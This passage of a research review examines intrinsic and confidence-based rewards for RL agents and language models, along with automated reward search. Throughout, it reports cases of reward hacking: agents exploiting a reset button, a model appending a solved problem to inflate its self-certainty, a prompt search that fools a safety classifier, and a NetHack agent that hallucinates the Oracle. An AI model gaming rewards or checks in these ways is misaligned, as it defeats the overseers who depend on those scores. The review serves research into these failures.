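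Homeostatic rewards can help an agent learn the intended task. With one variant of PPO, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey on the task reward alone, and all 20 did with the homeostatic reward and no reset. Much of that help came from the rewards for keys and doors, which a person had chosen with the task in mind. A simple novelty bonus did better than a homeostatic reward based only on the need for new views.

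### Fading, constraining or repaying the bonus

If a bonus changes the optimum, it can be removed before training ends. Forbes and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and colleagues that does this by lowering β step by step to 0. Once β reaches 0, the optimal policies are those of the task, but the agent gets no more help exploring, so someone has to guess when it has explored enough. Kayal and colleagues expected the reward of "Diversity Is All You Need" to conflict with the task, so they dropped it before training on the task began.

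Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, keep the bonus and impose a condition on it. Write J_E for the expected return from the task reward and J_I for the weighted return from the bonus. They maximise

J_E + J_I, subject to J_E = the highest J_E that any policy achieves

Suppose one policy earns 10 from the task and 1 from the bonus, a second earns 10 and 2, and a third earns 9 and 4. The third has the highest total, 13, but the constraint rules it out because it earns one point less from the task than the others. The second policy is therefore chosen. Under the constraint, the bonus only breaks ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

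To solve this, the method turns the constraint into a penalty of λ for each point of task reward by which a policy falls short. This is the same as giving the task reward a weight of 1 + λ, and in the example any λ above 1 is enough. In effect, the method adjusts β automatically, lowering it when the bonus reduces task reward and raising it when it doesn't.

Nobody knows the highest achievable J_E in advance, so the algorithm has to search for it during training. In DoorKey with γ = 0.995, an agent trained only on the task reward never reaches the goal, so an estimate based on that agent would be 0, and any policy would satisfy a constraint set at 0. Forbes and colleagues add that the method needs extra networks and settings and isn't guaranteed in general to preserve the optimal policies.

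Their own approach does guarantee it, by making the agent pay back what it earns. In the simplest version, the agent collects its bonuses as usual and loses the whole sum, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. Whatever it does, the bonuses come to 0 overall. A more general version spreads out the repayments. For instance, each bonus F can fall due D steps later:

F′_t = F_t − F_{t−D} / γ^D

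with anything still owing due on the last step. If γ = 0.995 and D = 10, a bonus of 0.5 costs the agent 0.53 ten steps later, and the two cancel after discounting.

The proof works because each future bonus cancels against its own later deduction. Only the deductions for past bonuses remain, and these are the same whatever the agent does next, since it can't change the past. The argument fails if a bonus depends on the agent's later actions, which excludes most forms of empowerment but not counts, curiosity or RND. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written as a bonus with later deductions, so the method is as general as potential shaping.

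They tried several versions on the DoorKey task in which the plain bonus had led to dawdling.

| Bonus (β = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid on the last step | Never | – |
| Repaid on the last step, measured from the average bonus | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
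| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The version with a ten-step delay learned about five times as fast as the plain bonus and didn't dawdle. But one version can succeed while another with the same guarantee fails. A large penalty on the last step teaches the agent, for a while, to avoid the end of an episode, which is where the goal is. With β = 0.02, the version that subtracts the bonus after a single step also never converged. Designers can't use a theorem about optimal policies to choose the delay, and the results appear to come from one training run per setting.

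Metoyer cites later work by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2025), who measured how count, curiosity and randomness bonuses change agents' behaviour in the same family of grid tasks. They found that a repayment scheme reduced some of the reward hacking.

None of these remedies addresses the other two kinds of failure. Taking back a count bonus doesn't turn it into a measure of information, so it gives an agent facing the alarm no reason to inspect. In Metoyer's tasks, the optimal policy already solved the task, so guaranteeing that it still does adds nothing. Penalizing the useless action worked there, but this requires knowing which action is useless.

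### Would a limited agent be better off with a changed optimum?

A more basic objection to preserving the task's optimal policies is that an agent unable to find or carry out one of them may do better with a reward that has a different optimal policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues' simulated bird had a faulty model of where worms appear, and it needed a permanent novelty reward to keep finding them. If later penalties had cancelled that reward, the bird would have got stuck.

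The DoorKey results support the opposite conclusion. That agent was also limited, with a partial view and a finite amount of training, but it did best when its bonus did not change the optimum. It needed help only to find the goal, and the bonus hindered it afterwards. The bird needed help throughout its life because its model would never improve.

An experiment could test this explanation by comparing three forms of one bonus, with a constant β, with β fading to 0, and with repayments. Researchers would tune each form equally hard on a separate set of tasks. They would then train agents with different limits, such as a short memory, a short planning horizon or a small training budget, and score them on the task reward alone, over all of training and at the end. The tasks should be small enough to compute the optimal policy under each reward, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell a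 changed optimum from a failure to learn.

If the constant bonus still leads at the end of long training for agents with poor memory, but loses its lead when their memory improves, then Singh and colleagues are right about such agents. In that case, requiring the bonus to preserve the optimal policy would hold them back. If the lead appears only early in training, agents need the bonus only temporarily, and the designer should fade it out or take it back later. If a bonus that is taken back later matched the constant one even for the most limited agents, there would be little reason to change the optimal policy.

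## Can a language model's own confidence serve as its reward?

The bonuses in the previous section supplemented a reward for the task itself. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models on intrinsic rewards alone, using questions without reference answers.

A program can reward a correct mathematics solution only if somebody has supplied the answer, and working code only if somebody has written tests. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that this restricts training to subjects with carefully prepared answers or tests, and that people may struggle to judge the work of models that surpass them. A reward computed from the model's own output would avoid both problems.

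Curiosity-based rewards encourage an agent to seek surprise, while newer confidence-based rewards encourage a model to be certain or to give the same answer each time. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the two can conflict, since novelty draws a model towards unfamiliar responses while confidence concentrates its probability on a few. Rewarding confidence makes sense only if the model tends to be right when it is sure.

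### Four measures of confidence

At each position t in a response, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v). Let U be the distribution that gives all tokens the same probability. The *self-certainty* of a response with T tokens is its average distance from U:

r = (1/T) × Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61.

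Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, without reference answers. The table gives its accuracy on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
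| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics and better on code, which was not in the training data. Some of the benefit comes from learning to respond in the expected form. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

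*Token-level entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the reward is its average with the sign reversed:

r = −(1/T) × Σ H(p_t), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The same three pairs of probabilities give −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6 per cent after 30 steps, while a model trained on real test results scored 15.4 per cent after 100 steps.

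*Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote:

r = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T)

A similar measure averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so that longer responses do not automatically score lower. In Jin and colleagues' study, the averaged version peaked at 15.1 per cent after 50 steps.

*Majority vote* compares whole answers. The model answers the same question N times, and the reward is

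r = 1 if the response gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a test's questions without using the answers. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. The method works only where software can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for computer programs.

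### Sharpening

A model can improve even when its reward doesn't depend on which answers are correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this improvement to *sharpening*, in which training makes a model more likely to give the responses it already favoured.

Training of this kind commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If c is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new policy has

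new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/c)

Under majority vote, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. With c = 1, a full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.6 and the right one with 0.4, and the model gives enough responses for the wrong one to win the vote.

| Full updates | Odds of the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer |
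|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the right answer had started at 0.6, it would have risen just as fast.

A real update goes only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's probability still converges to 1 if it stays the most common and every update makes some progress. They checked this on four problems, using 1,024 responses per update. The most common answer's share of the responses rose from between 7 and 15 per cent at the start to more than 98 per cent after 50 updates. The paper extends the argument to the other confidence rewards.

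Sharpening can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 70 per cent of questions and 0.4 on the rest, with a single wrong alternative each time. Its accuracy is initially 54 per cent. Once it always gives the more probable answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent, although the more probable answer has not changed on any question.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its most likely response was correct. On the other three, the most likely response went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

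### The rise and the fall

Next, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each of five rewards: the four above and average log-probability. At first, majority vote matched or beat training on correct answers. With further training, its reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. The team tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses and penalty strength, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

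The rewards failed in different ways:

- Under sequence probability, responses became very short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003, so the model earns more by leaving out its reasoning.
- Under token-level entropy and average log-probability, the model repeated itself. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each. Adding 900 tokens of predictable repetition, with an entropy of 0.01 each, cuts the average from 0.5 to 0.06.
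- Self-certainty and majority vote declined more slowly, without collapsing in the first pass through the data.

A mistaken majority vote does more damage as the model's responses become more uniform, because more of the rewards it produces are wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and out of ten responses, three give 5, two give 7 and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote picks 5, but the five scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so half of the rewards are right. Once all ten responses are 5, every reward is wrong.

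Sharpening the answers to each question separately would not produce the whole decline, though. In the example where 70 per cent of favourite answers are correct, accuracy would rise to 70 per cent and stay there. For it to fall after that, training on some questions must change the model's favourite answers to others, which can happen because the same parameters produce all the answers.

### Small datasets and the time to collapse

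Experiments that varied the amount of training data support this explanation. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on random subsets of the problems. With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable. With 512 or more, it learned to collect the reward while its accuracy fell. In three repetitions, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did. The model also moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers through small, local changes, while hundreds of problems force a broader change in how it responds.

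Another, simpler reason may be that Zuo and colleagues' algorithm scores each response relative to others for the same question, so it has nothing left to reinforce once all the responses agree. With 32 problems, the responses of He and colleagues' model soon agreed almost completely.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps none of the votes was right, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems improved, so the improvement did not come from learning correct answers to the training problems. They cite an earlier study that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format, which a model can learn just as well from wrong answers as from right ones.

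They also measured how long models take to collapse. Their *model collapse step* is the first step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse also improved more from ordinary training on correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it took between 14 and 195 steps, and testing all seven models used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them in full. The measurement could help developers choose which model to train. He and colleagues say that the measurement needs no correct answers, but checking the majority-vote rewards against the true ones requires them.

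### Code and larger models

Jin and colleagues tested whether these results carry over to programming. They compared four rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, performance improved early under all four, then plateaued or declined. Under self-certainty, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200. By step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on test results still wrote about 5,300. According to the paper's appendix, responses under the other three rewards instead grew to nearly the 8,192-token limit with the default settings.

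Training on confidence might still be useful as a first stage before training on real tests. Jin and colleagues took a model after 50 steps of self-certainty training and gave it 40 steps with test results, which brought it to 15.1 per cent, about the same as using test results throughout. Switching to test results at step 105 gave only 12.0 per cent. The first stage can therefore reduce the number of tests needed, but it did not improve the final result and lowered it when it went on too long.

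The two studies differ on whether a small dataset is safe. He and colleagues got stable results by training with majority vote on 40 competition problems. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of a programming benchmark, which slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. These results may be compatible, because 279 lies between the sizes that were stable and unstable in the mathematics experiments, and the two studies used different rewards.

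The evidence on model size is harder to reconcile. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models did better after majority-vote training, and attributed this to their more accurate votes. In He and colleagues' longer runs on more problems, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed sooner than a 3-billion one. Jin and colleagues got their best self-certainty result with Qwen3-4B, which scored 41.5 per cent on one set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 34.6 per cent when the reward came from real test results. On a newer set, the two rewards led to nearly equal scores of 26.3 and 26.5 per cent. That run lasted only 105 steps, so it does not show whether the model would have collapsed later.

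Random rewards are a useful comparison because they favour no response on average. Zhao and colleagues report that random rewards caused a catastrophic collapse, while self-certainty gave stable improvements. But with Jin and colleagues' smallest model and a longer response limit, random rewards gave 15.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, slightly more than the best confidence reward at 14.5 per cent. Rewards based on real test results gave 18.5 per cent. A gain over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the confidence reward itself helped.

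### Does confidence stay informative?

Zhao and colleagues found that it mattered which model computed self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the responses, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score but ruined its accuracy. It did not learn to do this when the current model did the scoring. Refitting the discriminator helped similarly when the reward came from demonstrations, but the demonstrations were a fixed standard, whereas a model that scores itself changes the standard as it trains. He and colleagues' longer runs suggest that scoring with the current model only delays the failure.

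Zhao and colleagues also report that, in mathematics, self-certainty training made a model's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found the opposite in programming. Training raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and confidence separated the two less well than it did after training on test results.

Both comparisons pooled responses to many questions, which can hide how well the reward works on each one. If a model is 90 per cent confident on easy questions, which it always gets right, and 50 per cent confident on hard ones, which it always gets wrong, confidence separates right from wrong perfectly across the test. But it doesn't help choose between two responses to the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that confidence measures which match average accuracy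 well often fail to help with this choice. The choice matters more for training, since the algorithms in these studies compare responses to the same question.

### Adding doubt, novelty or a check

Several methods change how the vote works. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards information by reducing dozens of responses to one answer, and that on hard problems the most common answer is often wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. This should help when votes are split, but it would not help when nearly every response gives the same wrong answer.

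A vote can also go wrong by chance. If the right answer has probability 0.6 and there is only one alternative, a vote among nine responses picks the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when labels chosen by vote are reliable. More responses make the vote more dependable but can speed up sharpening. In He and colleagues' experiments, training with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps, while training with 8 remained stable for a full pass through the data.

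Yang, Fu and colleagues address the loss of variety with EVOL-RL, which selects answers by majority vote and also rewards responses whose meaning differs from the others. In principle, this keeps alternative lines of reasoning available for longer. The vote still decides which answer counts as correct, so rewarding novelty cannot by itself correct a confident mistake.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can change which answer wins the vote. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the right answer has 0.4. If a confirmed response counted twice and the tool confirmed only the right answer, that answer would win by 0.8 to 0.6. Training would then make the model more likely to give it.

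He and colleagues had the model check its own answers to the same kind of number puzzle as in Countdown-Code, where reaching the target is hard but checking a solution is easy. The model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate step whether it followed the rules and hit the target, and this verdict was the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60 to over 80 per cent. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well the model can follow the checking instructions.

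### Evidence of ability beyond sharpening

Zuo and colleagues found that majority-vote training can make a model more accurate than its own original majority vote, which would be impossible if the training only sharpened the model's answers to each question. In He and colleagues' appendix, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent by voting over 1,024 responses per question, while the trained model averaged 68.1 per cent with single responses. (The appendix gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) He and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's ability.

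The result shows that favourite answers changed, contrary to the theorem's assumption that they stay fixed, but not that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. Suppose a sound method produces the favourite answer on most questions but only 30 per cent of responses on another. Training on the first group could make the method more common everywhere, so that it produces the favourite answer on the last question too. The model would then be more accurate than its old vote while using a method it already had. Learning to finish its answers in the right format could have a similar effect.

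Stronger evidence would come from problems that the original model almost never solves. Identifying these problems takes many attempts, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt has only a 23 per cent chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99 per cent. Lucky guesses would also have to be rare, which makes AIME unsuitable because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Proofs that a computer can check would work better.

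If a model trained only on confidence or agreement regularly solved such problems, and models trained on random rewards or on format alone did not, the reward would have added ability. If the model improved only on problems that the original model sometimes solved, sharpening would be enough to explain the gains. Sharpening could still be useful, because a model that gives its best answer the first time does not need dozens of attempts and a vote.

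## Does automated search find rewards that resist exploitation?

Unlike confidence training, a search over reward functions still uses an outside score. It automates the trial and error that engineers already use to design rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

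### How experts do by hand

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward for the hungry-thirsty grid, where an agent must drink before it can eat. Each person had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Using the agent's score as the reward, 1 for each step without hunger, would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97 per cent of the participants wrote a more elaborate reward.

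The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward to separate bad rewards from failures to learn. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

| | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Drink for ever |
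| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct for adjacent corners; stay hungry for opposite ones |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry or only thirsty fell in between. This is a sensible ranking of situations, and 83 per cent of participants reasoned similarly. But an agent adds up its rewards, so it can keep collecting 0.3 on every step at the water, whereas walking to the food risks several steps at −1. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

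The study also found rewards that worked well with one learning algorithm and failed with another. Participant 20 tried a reward that gave an agent trained with DDQN, a standard deep-learning method, about 138,000 well-fed steps out of a million, but submitted one that gave the same method about 1,000. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That count is probably inflated, since someone who tries four rewards has several chances to discard one that does better with some algorithm.

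Simulations give firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, once with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07. For two rewards picked at random, the one that did better at γ = 0.99 would also do better at γ = 0.8 only about 54 per cent of the time.

### Why a program can make the same mistakes

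A program that scores trained agents would reject participant 25's reward, because the resulting agent only drinks and so scores nothing, but it would accept participant 23's reward if every trial placed food and water in adjacent corners. If the program trains every candidate with the same algorithm, it may well choose a reward that suits only that algorithm. The lifetime rewards of Zheng, Oh and colleagues did carry over to other kinds of learner, though only in small grid worlds.

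Search also favours lucky candidates. Training is noisy, so two runs with the same reward can end very differently, and the candidate with the highest measured score is likely to be one whose runs went well. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the effect. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of s, and measurement adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the best of K candidates is overrated on average by

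κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With 16 candidates and s = e = 0.1, the winner's score is about 0.13 too high. Four times as many runs per candidate would halve e and cut the excess to 0.04.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores in language models that rewrite their own instructions. They did not study reward search, but the selection step is the same. Choosing among rewrites with the same 16 test questions throughout produced final scores 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

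An overrated reward may be mediocre rather than exploitable, with a score inflated by luck. Fresh runs in the same environments will reveal the luck, but not exploits that aren't possible in those environments.

### A searched reward on a new task

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested both problems in one experiment. His earlier study rewarded agents for relieving hand-written needs, but in this one a search designed the needs. There were four, with one relieved by seeing a new view, one by picking something up, one by dropping something, and one by opening or closing a door or opening a box. The search set twelve numbers, three for each need: its weight, how much each event relieved it, and how quickly it grew back.

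He ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an algorithm that shifts its sampling towards the best-scoring candidates. He used each candidate to train three agents on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box, and scored it by the agents' average success rate over the whole of training. He then trained ten new agents per task with each of the three best candidates from each search, bringing the total to 1,560 training runs.

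| Search | Scores of the three finalists in the search | Scores of the same three on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

In the fresh runs, every CMA-ES finalist scored lower, every random-search finalist scored higher, and the ranking of the two searches reversed. Selection of lucky runs would explain the lower CMA-ES scores but not the higher random-search scores. Metoyer suggests that the fresh runs may have had different random starting conditions that happened to affect the scores, but he tested neither explanation. If the new conditions were easier for all the finalists, the original CMA-ES scores were inflated by more than the amount they fell.

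He took the best finalist from each search and trained 20 new agents per task, including KeyCorridor, a task that neither search had used. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in a side room and open a locked door elsewhere. Before either search began, he had published the comparisons he would make.

| Reward added to the task's own | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) | KeyCorridor runs solved |
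|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-written needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES winner beat the first three rows on the held-out task, so the search did more than fit its two training tasks. The hand-written reward did much better there, presumably because Metoyer had specified which events mattered. On KeyCorridor, it counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it did not include such information, it did far worse than the reward found by the search.

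The CMA-ES winner rewards only the first door an agent opens in each episode. KeyCorridor has several doors, and Metoyer suspects that agents often collected this reward before they reached the locked one. He hasn't tested this either, but if he is right, it would be a clear case of a search fitting its environments, since DoorKey and UnlockPickup each have a single door.

### A button the search never included

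Metoyer next retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner and gave them the free reset button from his earlier study. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286.

He had predicted the collapse from the weights alone. Each need starts at 0.5 and contributes its weight times the square of its value, so a reset on the first step yields a quarter of the sum of the weights, or 0.64. That is also the most an agent can earn from the needs in an episode. With the button, agents earned 0.637 on average while pressing it on only 8 per cent of steps late in training, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. As in the earlier study, this looks more like a failure to learn the task than skilled tampering.

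The search could not have prevented this, because the button had no effect during the search and two rewards that would respond to it differently got the same score. The random-search winner did about as well as the CMA-ES winner on the training tasks, but it has smaller weights, one of them negative, and the same formula gives it only 0.175 for an immediate reset. Metoyer didn't test it with the button, so nobody knows whether it would have resisted exploitation.

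### Rewards written by language models

A language model trained on text about keys and doors might avoid errors that a search over twelve numbers cannot. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this on similar grid tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the reward code. When the model had a single attempt at writing the reward, agents on DoorKey succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 47 points, which means that most rewards either worked or failed completely. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. Other rewards used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on information the environment doesn't provide.

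In the proposed remedy, after a short training run, a program checks for warning signs, such as an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent. It then passes its diagnosis to the language model, which revises the reward.

| What the language model received | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Retries with training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
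| The same, plus a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement on KeyCorridor came with the list, before any diagnosis. In a stricter comparison, the model had the list and a full description of the interface from the start, so only the effect of revision was tested. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Much of the remedy therefore consists of warning the model about mistakes that people have already catalogued.

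The diagnosis can also do harm. Simulated running robots have no success flag, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, reported reward hacking every time, and led the model to remove useful parts of the reward. Even on KeyCorridor, switching off the reward-hacking check raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, though each setting had only three runs.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) tests candidate rewards by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and comparing the copies on the task itself. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, the rankings were unstable while the agent still performed poorly, and early trials sometimes favoured a reward that another later overtook. Starting with the reward favoured early and then switching to the later one gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the later reward throughout. But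 the best schedule varied from one set of generated rewards to another. Short trials, which searches rely on to save computation, can therefore reject a reward that the agent would need once it had improved.

### When the score is wrong

All these checks rely on the task's own score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, points out that Eureka ties its generated code to the task by ranking candidates by this score. The systems the survey reviews that write safety monitors for robots have no equivalent. However, if the score measures the task poorly, ranking by it won't reliably tie the code to the task.

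*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published reward-search methods on simulated robots, and two of the researchers rated videos of the results. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that hop backwards or rock in place, which earned about as much, so the flaw lay in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

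Two raters are few, but they are enough to reject that scratch. The bigger concern is that it might pass a visual check. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks but only 0.26 on the humanoid, partly because forces and speeds are hard to judge from video. A vision model judging the same clips would probably have the same difficulty.

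A search can also exploit its judge directly. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier scored the responses, and the search filled its archive with prompts that led the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe.

### Hallucinating the goal

The strangest example comes from NetHack. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues (2023) showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of game messages and asked which was the better sign of progress. They turned its preferences into an intrinsic reward and added this to the task's own reward. In the hardest task, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. The new agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

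The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only what appeared on the screen, so it recorded a success.

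Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick, and those trained on the intrinsic reward alone played cautiously, much like a person. The exploit needed both, since the intrinsic reward trained the agent to survive and the illusion triggered the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

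This is a problem for reward search. Testing the two rewards separately would have revealed nothing, and years of work with weaker agents had not exposed the flaw in the success check. A search that ranked the two prompts by recorded success would have had no basis for preferring the honest one.

### Adding known exploits to the search

Metoyer advises including exploits one can anticipate, such as a reset button, in the search environments. This is sound for those exploits, because a reward that fails when the button works would get a low score and the search would move on to other rewards. Klissarov and colleagues did something similar by changing the Oracle task so that success didn't count during hallucinations. Their agent still did well, though with a lower success rate.

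But they made that change after watching the agent. How to deal with exploits nobody has thought of is still an open question, though some methods partly address it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* suggests automatically checking a reward's structure and searching for counterexamples. For instance, a program could add up the reward around closed loops of moves, which would have caught the agent walking in circles before any training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to the programs that check language models' answers, feeding them many odd inputs to find wrong answers that they accept. Neither approach requires anyone to name the exploit in advance, but both require a general description of what an exploit looks like, such as a profitable loop or an accepted wrong answer. Eating a yellow mold doesn't obviously fit either description.

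A search exposed to enough different exploits might find rewards that also resist new ones. To test this, one team would run the search with some kinds of exploit present, such as resets and repeatable pickups. A second team, without knowing which rewards the search found, would build other kinds, such as misleading sensors and faulty success checks. The teams would then use these new exploits to compare the rewards with those from an equally large search that contained no exploits. They would need to repeat each search several times, because a single winning reward from each is weak evidence about the method.

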